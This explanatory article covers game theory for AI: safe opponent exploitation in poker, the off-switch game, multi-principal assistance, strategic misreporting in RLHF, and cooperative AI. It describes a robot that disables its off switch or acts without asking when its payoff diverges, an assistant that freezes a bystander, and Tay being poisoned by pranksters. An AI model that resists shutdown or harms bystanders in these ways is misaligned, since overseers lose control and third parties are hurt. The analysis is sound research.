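A player using a restricted Nash response can lose as much as the strategy's full exploitability in every round, indefinitely. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent while expecting at least the value of the game over the whole match. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

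The method relies on gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play. Ordinary rock, paper, scissors has no gifts, not even playing rock half the time, because every move breaks even against the uniform mixture. A safe player therefore never leaves that mixture.

Suppose, though, that a player can also fumble by showing no sign in time, which loses 1 whatever the other player does. A fumble is a gift of 1. One of the algorithms that Jeary and Turrini adapt from Ganzfried and Sandholm keeps a running balance of gifts, starting at zero, and repeats these steps every round:

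1. Compute the best response to the current model of the opponent, and its exploitability.
2. If the balance covers that exploitability, play the best response. Otherwise play the equilibrium strategy.
3. When the opponent has moved, add what the chosen strategy earns on average against that move, minus the value of the game.

After one fumble the balance is 1, just enough to play paper for one round. If the opponent shows rock, the balance rises to 2, and if she shows paper, it stays at 1. If she shows scissors, it drops to 0 and the player returns to the uniform mixture. Even if the fumble was bait and she plays scissors from then on, she wins back only the 1 she gave away. The third step uses averages so the player never stakes winnings that came from luck. For example, the balance doesn't rise when a uniform mixture happens to beat rock.

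In poker, the third step is harder because the player can't see the opponent's cards during the hand or her plans for situations that didn't arise. The algorithm waits until the hand is over and her cards are visible, then assumes that she would have played as well as possible wherever nobody saw her act. It therefore counts only the mistakes she must have made. *Safe Equilibrium* mentions related methods that don't wait until the balance covers a full best response. They play the best response within a limit on exploitability that changes from round to round. With a balance of 1/3, a player using such a method could already play the mixture of rock and paper.

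All of this requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute for two-player no-limit hold'em, a game with about $10^{161}$ decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy the player starts with. The player can then exploit mistakes without falling below that worst case, though it may be low if the starting strategy is poor.

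### Teaching a false habit

An opponent who knows that someone is modelling her can fake a habit and then exploit the modeller's response to it. This resembles faking an objective, but she only has to fake a pattern of moves.

Suppose row plays uniformly for 100 rounds while it counts her moves, and from then on always plays whichever sign would have done best against the full record. In those 100 rounds she shows rock 50 times, and paper and scissors 25 times each. She loses nothing on average by doing this, because every sign breaks even against uniform play. Row then switches to paper and she switches to scissors. Paper remains the best reply to the full record until she has shown scissors 13 more times, so row loses 13 rounds in a row before it changes to rock. If she knows how row chooses, she can predict that change, answer with paper, and keep winning.

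One defence is to forget old moves. Villacorta, Pelta and Lamata (2012) study this in *Forgetting as a way to avoid deception in a repeated imitation game*, where one player learns to copy another who may act to confuse it. If row remembered only the last 20 rounds, it would typically abandon paper after about three losses instead of 13. But 20 rounds is a small sample, so row would often see habits that were not there.

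Limiting exploitability protects row whatever the opponent is planning. The mixture of one-third rock and two-thirds paper would lose at most 1/3 a round to the same trick. If row kept a balance of gifts, she could win back no more than she had lost in setting up the trick. In the ordinary game she could not set it up at all, but row would also win nothing from someone who really does favour rock.

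### Checking a strategy before playing it

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) combine restricted responses with a direct check of the risk. Their program counts how often an opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations. It treats a habit as real only when the data rule out anything close to equilibrium play, and then assumes the smallest deviation the data allow. It computes restricted responses for different levels of trust in the model, calculates the most each could lose to a perfect opponent, and plays a response only if this loss is within a fixed limit. Since the check does not use the model, a wrong model can make the program miss profits but cannot push its expected loss over the limit.

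The test used Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, with 24 scripted opponents, 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain per hand, late in the match | Most exploitable strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with trust fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Best response half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
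| Perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Randomly alternating between a best response and equilibrium play gained slightly more but exceeded the budget almost fourteenfold. This mixture has the same flaw as mixing paper with uniform play in rock, paper, scissors. The restricted response with fixed trust did nearly as well as the full program, so most of the gain came from the 2007 idea. The check matters because nobody knows beforehand which level of trust is safe. On a subset of six opponents, fixing trust at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

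Li and Huang also tested the false-habit trap. Their opponent showed a strong bias across many decisions, then switched to the best reply once the program began to exploit that bias. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, while a version with no budget lost 1.25. Unlike a balance of gifts, the budget allows a small loss on every hand, up to a limit the player sets.

The program earned less than a fifth of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge, mainly because habits take so long to confirm. Detecting that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands supply only tens for each group of situations. Of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out, the program acted against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing from three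 opponents whose blunders were worth about 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter, because the relevant situation came up too rarely. The exact check also limits the method to games small enough for a computer to search completely.

### Language models at the poker table

Researchers now use poker to test whether language models can adapt to an opponent. *Game Arena* (2026) has them play two-player no-limit hold'em and instructs them to follow equilibrium strategy by default, deviating only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. Both players see each other's cards after every hand, even if someone folded. This makes habits much easier to spot than in ordinary poker, where a player who folds to a big bet may never learn whether it was a bluff. The organisers also use a duplicate format, which mirrors hands to reduce the effect of luck.

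A language model can also identify an opponent's habit and fail to act on it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports mismatches between models' reasoning and their play, along with factual misunderstandings and a reliance on rules of thumb. Reinforcement learning improved the style of the models' reasoning but did not make their game theory accurate. *Poker Arena* (2026) therefore scores how well a model assesses its opponent in its written reasoning, and separately tests whether that assessment changes its play. It also distinguishes deliberate bluffs from accidental aggression with a weak hand.

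Weak play may not be a lasting limitation, since *PokerSkill* (2026) claims expert-level poker from language models without extra training or equilibrium-solving software. But expert play doesn't show that a model can exploit an opponent safely, because a player can play that well by staying close to equilibrium and ignoring the opponent's habits. A better test would pit the model against an opponent that feigns a habit, as in Li and Huang's experiment, and measure how much the model loses before it stops believing in the habit.

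## Why assistance breaks down when interests conflict

A player can use an opponent model for its own benefit, whatever the opponent wants. An assistant's model of a person benefits her only if the assistant acts on it in her favour. The argument that it will do so has four steps:

1. The person and the assistant receive the same reward, and only the person knows what it is.
2. She therefore gains by showing the assistant what she wants.
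3. Her behaviour is therefore good evidence about her objective.
4. An assistant that is unsure of her objective therefore gains by letting her overrule it.

The paperclip and block-building examples in the first section support the claims about teaching and evidence. The claim about deferring to her comes from a model called the off-switch game.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot would not disable the switch.

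A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, where a negative $U$ means harm. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is always the same as hers.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ on average. If the robot waits, she allows the action only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 7. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving the decision to her. If she never makes mistakes, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

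$$\Delta = \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0), \;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0) \,\big\}$$

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, here 7, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once, here 6. Neither can be negative, so waiting never hurts, and it helps whenever good and bad outcomes are both possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff.

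The result is weaker if she makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability $e$, regardless of the stakes. Waiting is then worth $7(1-e) - 6e$, which beats acting at once if $e$ is below 6/13, or about 46%. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was worth 10, it would wait only if $e$ were below about 9.5%. A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from her, so it does worse by waiting if she might choose wrongly. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off.

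In the model of error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the person errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{she overrules the robot's best guess})$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly her decisions depend on the action's value to her. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if her interventions were random. So the robot has most reason to wait when it is very unsure of the action's value to her and her decisions depend strongly on that value.

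In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's value more when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

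### An assistant with an opposed payoff

Both this paper and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) define the robot's goal as maximising the person's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with economic models of employment, in which workers have interests of their own. Suppose instead that the robot receives $-U$ and has the same belief as before.

| Robot's choice | Person's average payoff | Robot's, if shared | Robot's, if opposed |
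|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 7 | 7 | −7 |

Waiting is now the opposed robot's worst choice, because in general it earns $-\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never more than the robot would get by acting at once or by switching itself off. The uncertainty that made waiting attractive when the payoff was shared now makes it harmful to the robot, because the human would use what she knows against it.

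Teaching, inference and payment fail too. In the two-state game with opposed payoffs, the informed player loses by teaching, and if she hides the state by choosing her action with a coin toss, her behaviour gives no evidence about it. She can't pay for help either. In a zero-sum game, the assistant loses one unit for every unit she gains, so any payment large enough to compensate the assistant cancels her gain.

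Full agreement isn't necessary, though. Suppose the robot receives $V$ when the action goes ahead and nothing otherwise. Waiting is better than acting at once if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,V \mid U<0\,] < 0$$

which means that the actions she would stop are, on average, bad for the robot as well. Say the robot gains a bonus $b$ from acting, so that $V = U + b$. In the example she stops only the action worth −20, so the robot still waits if $b$ is below 20. If it is above 20, the robot acts without asking. A moderate conflict of interest may therefore leave the robot's deference intact, much as a small bias in the department budget example left room for some honest talk.

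### Helping one person against another

An assistant can fully share its user's payoff and still take part in a conflict with someone else. For example, a buyer's negotiating program gains whatever the buyer gains, but if the buyer and seller are only haggling over the price, the seller loses that amount. All four steps hold between the buyer and her program, so she should tell it the most she would pay, and it should check with her when unsure.

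A player may have to teach her assistant in front of her opponent. Suppose that in the opposed two-state game, the row player sees the state and makes the first move, and then her assistant plays for her. If she can tell the assistant the state privately, the pair can earn about 2.56, the most an informed player can get. If her only way to show it the state is to play truthfully in the first round, the column player learns the state too, and the pair earns 0.5. She does better to choose her move by coin toss and leave her assistant ignorant of the state, because it can keep choosing moves the same way and the pair earns 2.5 in total.

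An assistant can also harm people who are not its user's opponents. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies assistants that help one user while a bystander shares the space. These assistants increase the user's empowerment instead of inferring what she wants. Empowerment is the mutual information between her actions and the states she can bring about some steps later. A person locked in a room has more empowerment if she has the key. The approach appeals to researchers because it doesn't require knowing the user's objective, and an assistant that misjudges that objective can do damage.

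In the original experiments, the user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching the same square of a small grid. They could occupy it together, so their goals did not conflict. Yet in one layout, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box while making room for the user, and the bystander lost both empowerment and reward. The bystander lost both under all four measures of the user's options that Yang and colleagues tried, including a simple count of the squares the user could reach.

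An expanded version of the study used 400 random layouts and added an assistant that infers the user's goal and pursues it. The bystander counts as disempowered if she has less empowerment than she would alongside an assistant that acts at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
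| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander briefly | 27% | 96% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, inferring the user's goal was far more harmful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move randomly, so it gave the assistant less reason to stop her.

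The random baseline makes some of these harms hard to interpret. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never frees her because the user's goal is never there. She does worse than she would with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident, but no worse than she would with no assistant. When the assistant freezes her or parks on her goal square, it harms her by either standard.

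Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts, in 106 of which the ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly. The sum weighted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

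### Serving people who disagree

Adding up people's payoffs gives an assistant no guidance if two people are strictly opposed. If $R_1 + R_2 = 0$ in every outcome, an assistant that maximises the sum gets 0 whatever it does. It is indifferent between all outcomes, and learning what either person wants can't improve its result. Unequal weights don't produce a compromise, because

$$w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 = (w_1 - w_2)\,R_1$$

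and the assistant then works entirely for whoever has the larger weight.

The units in which people state their payoffs act as weights too. If the second person doubles all her numbers, the assistant works entirely for her. The first person can respond by tripling his. An assistant could instead maximise the payoff of whoever is worse off, which in a zero-sum game means choosing the outcome closest to a draw. But people can also influence that choice by moving the zero point on their payoff scales.

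Kalai and Kalai split a game of mixed motives into a shared part, where both players get the same payoff, and an opposed part, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding the two players' payoffs cancels the opposed part and leaves twice the shared part. In Chicken, an assistant that controlled both cars and maximized this sum would prevent a crash but would have no basis for choosing which driver swerves.

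Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the assistance game to several principals with different rewards. The robot tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. In the version they study most closely, each person first demonstrates a way of behaving, then the robot infers what everyone wants and acts. A person's total payoff is

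$$\alpha \times (\text{value to her of her own demonstration}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{value to her of what the robot does})$$

A robot with a single principal shares that person's objective, but when it has several, each wants the robot to favour her. She may therefore use her demonstration to influence the robot rather than to show her preferences honestly.

### Gibbard's theorem

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports or demonstrations into a decision. It is straightforward if every person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do, so nobody gains by anticipating the others. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem published by Allan Gibbard in 1973 to show that, for small enough $\alpha$, a straightforward deterministic mechanism must either limit the robot to two courses of behaviour or let one person dictate what it does. A later theorem by Gibbard shows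 that straightforward mechanisms that use chance must be lotteries over rules that either allow only two outcomes or let a single person choose from a fixed list of lotteries.

In a vote among three options, a person's best vote can depend on how the others vote. Suppose three people each vote for A, B or C, and the robot breaks ties at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. If the others vote for B and C, an honest vote for A creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for B makes B win and gives her 0.4. But if the others both vote for A or both vote for C, she has no reason to vote for B.

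Fickinger and colleagues found the same kind of incentive when a robot learns from demonstrations. They used a 5-by-6 grid whose squares have three features, and gave each person weights for how much she values each feature. The robot pooled two people's routes, used a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to infer a reward, and then optimised that reward. The first person had weights (0.9, 1, 0). When the second person had weights (1, 0, 0), the first did best by demonstrating honestly. When the second had weights (0, 0, 1), the best route their program found for the first person differed from the one she would have chosen on her own.

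The method makes exaggeration profitable because it chooses a reward under which the robot's behaviour has, on average, the same feature counts as the demonstrations. If she wants the robot's counts to be $F$ and the other person's route has counts $\phi_1$, she should aim for

$$\phi_2 = 2F - \phi_1$$

A shared thermostat that averages two requests works the same way. If she wants 20 degrees and the other person asks for 18, she should ask for 22. In the grid, the person with weights (1, 0, 0) valued a feature she also valued highly, so she probably had little to correct. The program that searched for her best route used approximations, so the experiment is stronger evidence that lying can help her than that honesty was exactly optimal in that case.

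A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, proves that a person can compute her best misleading route in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation. In less than a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme messages.

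### When lying has a price

Gibbard's theorem applies when demonstrations matter little beyond their effect on the robot. In the voting example, suppose each person also consumes the option she votes for and values this as much as the final choice. When the other two vote for B and C, the voter now does better by voting honestly for A, which gives her $0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83$, than by voting for B, which gives her $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$.

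The follow-up considers every way of dividing a total value of 1 among a voter's three options. Without the extra stake, a third of these divisions sometimes give the voter a reason to vote dishonestly. With the stake, the fraction falls to a ninth, so the stake makes two-ninths safe. The original paper instead gives a ninth as the share that the stake makes safe. A direct calculation supports the follow-up. Without the stake, the tie gives the voter a reason to lie only if the second-best option is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of the divisions. With the stake, twice that option's value must exceed the best option's value plus 1/3, which is true for a ninth.

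People have no incentive to choose dishonestly if they have a large enough stake in their own choices. Suppose each person makes one choice, values each option at a whole number from 0 to $M$, and weighs the direct consequences of that choice $\beta$ times as heavily as the robot's later action. A dishonest choice then lowers her payoff from the choice itself by at least $\beta$, and she can gain at most $M$ from the robot, so she is honest if $\beta > M$. If her values needn't be whole numbers, the required $\beta$ grows as the gap between her best and second-best options shrinks. In the grid experiment, the strategic person became honest once $\beta$ was above about 100, and the people's combined payoff rose significantly.

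The original paper's multi-armed bandit version shows how repetition discourages lying. Each arm is an option with a fixed payoff for each person. People know their own payoffs, but the robot never sees them. Each person pulls arms $T$ times while the robot watches, then the robot pulls once for everybody. If someone's best arm is worth 0.6 and her next best 0.4, she loses at least 0.2 each time she lies by pulling an arm other than her best. If she lies in more than a tenth of 31 pulls, she lies at least four times and loses at least 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 she could gain at most from the robot's single pull.

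A person can change which arm appears to be her favourite only by lying in at least half her pulls. Suppose no arm is worth more than $C$, each person's favourite beats her next best by more than $\epsilon$, and $T > 2C/\epsilon$. Then a robot that counts each person's apparent favourite as a vote is straightforward. This mechanism has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, but it doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem because the voters now care about their votes directly.

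The protection is strongest when the assistant has little effect on the outcome. In these examples, people do most of the work and the robot acts once at the end. If the robot acted a thousand times after watching 31 pulls, people would have plenty of reason to lie. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have avoided its problem by learning from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That would have deterred many pranksters, but it would also have excluded people who wouldn't chat with a bot from a work account.

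Honest demonstrations can also leave out the information the robot needs most. Suppose two people value three arms at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle arm is best for the pair, with a total of 0.8, but neither person ever pulls it. A robot that watches one perfectly rational person and then commits to an arm has no regret, meaning no shortfall from the best arm once it starts to act. The original paper proves that with several people, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

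To learn more than people's favourites, Fickinger and colleagues propose letting each person choose repeatedly but carrying out each choice only once, so she has to name her second choice, then her third. People who value earlier rewards more will name their best remaining arm each time. An arm scores more points the sooner people name it, and the robot picks its final arm at random in proportion to these scores. The robot also has a 50% chance overall of stopping early and picking any arm with equal probability.

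With $M$ arms, the best total is at most $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times this mechanism's average total, up to a constant factor. This guarantee covers the worst case for large $M$, and the mechanism can do poorly in small examples. For the two people above, the middle arm scores 1 and each of the others scores 4/3, so the average total is 0.661, slightly less than the 0.667 from picking an arm uniformly at random.

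### Raters who misreport

Developers commonly adapt language models to people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model on these comparisons, often by first fitting a reward function. The raters' payoffs barely depend on the act of rating, so RLHF is close to the case where Gibbard's theorem applies.

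Raters can act strategically once they understand how developers combine their answers, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). It cites work showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, and five raters have given response A 6 points, B 7 and C 2. A sixth rater prefers A, then B, then C. If she ranks them honestly, A and B tie at 8 points. If she puts B last, A wins by 8 points to 7.

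*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves how much a single rater can distort the result. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. In one of the paper's examples, two raters each care about a different quality of a response, which we can call detail and warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A is better overall, with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if the rater who wants detail pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly, A's apparent total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer chooses B. The dishonest rater gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5.

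In the worst case, one strategic rater can reduce the raters' average payoff from nearly the maximum to nearly zero by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method that focuses on the worst-off rater can also be manipulated.

Making a method strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by misreporting, also limits how well it can serve the raters. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average payoff in the worst case, however much data it has. For ten raters, that is 10%. The proof turns each RLHF problem into a vote and applies Gibbard's theorem. Under the theorem, either one rater dictates the result, and the others may all want the opposite, or only two responses are possible, and both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

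Payments can avoid this trade-off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss her report causes others. In the example, the rater who lied would pay the 1/2 the other rater lost, more than the 1/4 she gained. The survey also mentions peer prediction, which can reward truthful opinions when nobody can check them against the facts. But VCG charges need a common unit for the raters' payoffs, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

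Their alternative is to estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median for each feature. If three people ask for 18, 19 and 22 degrees, the median is 19, and the person who wants 22 can't raise it by asking for 30. The method then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, given the remaining uncertainty about the weights. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided each rater's comparisons cover the possible policies well. If everyone is honest, the average payoff falls short of the best possible by roughly

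$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

up to constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first term, but each rater must then provide 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

These guarantees require that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which the choice between A and B does not allow. They also require the median to be close to the mean. Suppose six raters give a feature a weight of 1 and four give it −5. The median is 1, so the method favours the feature, although the mean is −1.4. The median resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly raters feel, so it also ignores strong preferences that are sincere.

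*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes how every strategyproof method in effect gives each person a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on what the others report, then picks her favourite from it. She can't change the menu by lying, so she may as well be honest. Finding every method that meets this condition is a long-standing open problem, but the paper identifies some useful ones.

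One way to get honest votes is to hold a separate vote on each choice between two responses that the model will face. Gibbard's theorem allows honest voting between two options, and this rule runs many such votes at once. The rule relies on the assumption that a person's total payoff is the sum of her payoffs from the separate choices. Like the median, it can let a mildly interested majority override a minority with much more at stake.

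Another rule, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and does what she wants. If nobody's payoff can be negative, this achieves at least $1/k$ of the best possible average, because each of the $k$ people gets her favourite outcome with probability $1/k$. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee more in the worst case they consider. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can achieve the same average effects with a single model, without drawing lots each time. For two raters whose interests are strictly opposed, any rule gives a combined payoff of zero, but random dictatorship gives each an equal chance of getting her way and no reason to lie.

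## How cooperative AI research treats opposed interests

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how people and machines can find outcomes that leave them all better off. In the paper that set out the field's research agenda, Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation is impossible only under pure conflict, which is rare, and that machine learning researchers give such conflict too much attention. They conclude that the field should focus on games where the players have at least some common interest.

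### How rare pure conflict is

Cooperation is impossible under pure conflict by definition. To show that pure conflict is rare, Dafoe and colleagues consider games between two players with two actions each. If each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without ties, there are 144 distinct games, and the players share some interest in the overwhelming majority of them. For any ranking one player has, the other could have any of 24 rankings, only one of which is the exact reverse. The rankings are therefore fully opposed in one game in 24, or six of the 144.

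This count treats every game as equally likely, but real payoffs are not drawn at random. The designers of chess made one side's win the other's loss, and thieves and guards meet because they want the same property. If payoffs were random, exactly opposed interests would be very rare in larger games. With three actions each there are nine outcomes, and the chance that two random rankings are exact opposites is one in 362,880. Chess has vastly more outcomes, so the chance would be far smaller. Games with identical rankings are just as rare as games with opposite ones, at six of the 144, yet Dafoe and colleagues recommend more work on pure common interest.

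The count also doesn't account for the stakes. A few network intrusions may matter more than thousands of scheduling disputes. But some of the most destructive conflicts are not zero-sum, since both sides in a war would usually prefer to reach the same settlement without the destruction. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, hold that objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed in the vast majority of real strategic interactions. That is plausible, but the 144 games are not evidence for it, and Dafoe and colleagues present their own version of the claim as a belief.

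Dafoe and colleagues measured researchers' attention by using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by the kind of game they studied. They then looked at which kinds other papers cited. Work on pure conflict received about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They describe the sorting as a rough proxy. Even if it is accurate, most of the machine learning citations went to other multi-agent work, and the difference from economics doesn't show that economists have the balance right.

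Research on zero-sum games has also produced methods that are useful outside them. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of counterfactual regret minimisation, which researchers developed for poker. A program using this method plays against itself many times. For each decision, it keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than its actual play did, and favours the actions with the largest totals. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. Other researchers later used the method to improve play in mixed-motive games, although it is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium there.

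Dafoe and colleagues also give a better reason to study mixed motives, which is that some problems, such as trust and commitment, arise only when motives are mixed. This reason doesn't depend on how many games of each kind there are.

### Aligned assistants, opposed principals

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish vertical coordination, which means aligning an assistant with its principal, from horizontal coordination among several principals. If alignment succeeds, the principal and her assistant have a pure common interest. Cooperative AI researchers take the principals' preferences as given and study how the principals can do better together. Hammond and colleagues stress that alignment cannot prevent conflict between agents whose principals want different things.

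Inferring preferences is hard between principals for the same reason it is hard between opponents. Dafoe and colleagues note that conflicting incentives can lead agents to misrepresent their preferences. An agent may also pretend not to understand, as in Chicken when one driver announces that she will go straight and the other pretends not to hear.

Suppose a painting is worth 50 to its seller and either 60 or 80, with equal probability, to a buyer. Only the buyer knows which. The seller names a price, and he accepts or refuses it. She can't learn much by asking what he would pay, because a buyer who values the painting at 80 would say 60. At a price of 60 she always sells and gains 10. At 80 she sells half the time and gains 30, for an average of 15, so she charges 80. When the buyer values the painting at 60, they then miss a sale that would have created a gain of 10.

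Hammond and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between demanding more and risking refusal. They warn that more capable AI may not remove such failures by default, because the failures come from incentives. An agreement about how the seller will use the buyer's information could help. Suppose the buyer can prove what the painting is worth to him, and the seller binds herself to charge 58 to anyone who proves that he values it at 60. She now sells every time and averages 19, and the buyer averages 1 instead of nothing. Without her promise, she would charge 60 after seeing the proof, so he would have no reason to show it. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work on agents that reveal private information only if they are guaranteed not to end up worse off for doing so. Such guarantees may be easier for AI systems to arrange because other agents can inspect their code.

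### Changing the game

In the painting example, the promise changed what the buyer gained by being honest. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that "changing the game" in this way is the harder and more important part of cooperation. The main methods are side payments, contracts, commitments, institutions and trying to shape how another agent learns.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what these methods need. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Put another way, cooperating costs a player 0.5 and gives the other 1.5. Write $g$ for the benefit to the other player. If a player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the player's expected payoff is

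$$gq - 0.5p$$

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff, so each player is tempted to defect. If we lower $g$ to 0.5, the other player gains exactly what the cooperator loses, and the game becomes zero-sum. At $g = 0.6$, the players have a small common interest.

#### Side payments

Let $g$ be 1.5, and suppose each player can make a binding offer to pay the other 0.6 for cooperating. Anyone who receives this offer will cooperate, since 0.6 is more than the 0.5 cost of cooperating.

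| Who makes the offer | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Row only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Column only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If only the row player makes the offer, the column player cooperates and the row player defects. Row receives a benefit worth 1.5 and pays 0.6 for it. If both make the offer, the payments cancel and both cooperate. Each player therefore does better by making this offer than by making none, whatever the other does.

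A payment helps both players only if it is more than 0.5 and less than $g$. At $g = 0.6$, a payment of 0.55 leaves each 0.05 better off. In the zero-sum version, the only acceptable payment is 0.5, which leaves neither player better or worse off.

#### Contracts and commitments

If the row player commits to cooperating whatever the column player does, the column player defects and gets 1.5. If the row player instead commits to cooperating if and only if the column player does, the column player gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues point out that conditional commitments like this are much harder for one party to construct alone, so most are contracts that need everyone's consent.

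Separate promises can sometimes have the same effect. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states promise to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise.

A contract to cooperate is worth $g - 0.5$ to each player, so it is worth nothing in the zero-sum version, where $g = 0.5$. In any two-player zero-sum game, a contract that gave one player more than the value of the game would give the other less than they could get by refusing to sign. By the minimax theorem, a player also gains nothing by committing to a strategy unilaterally.

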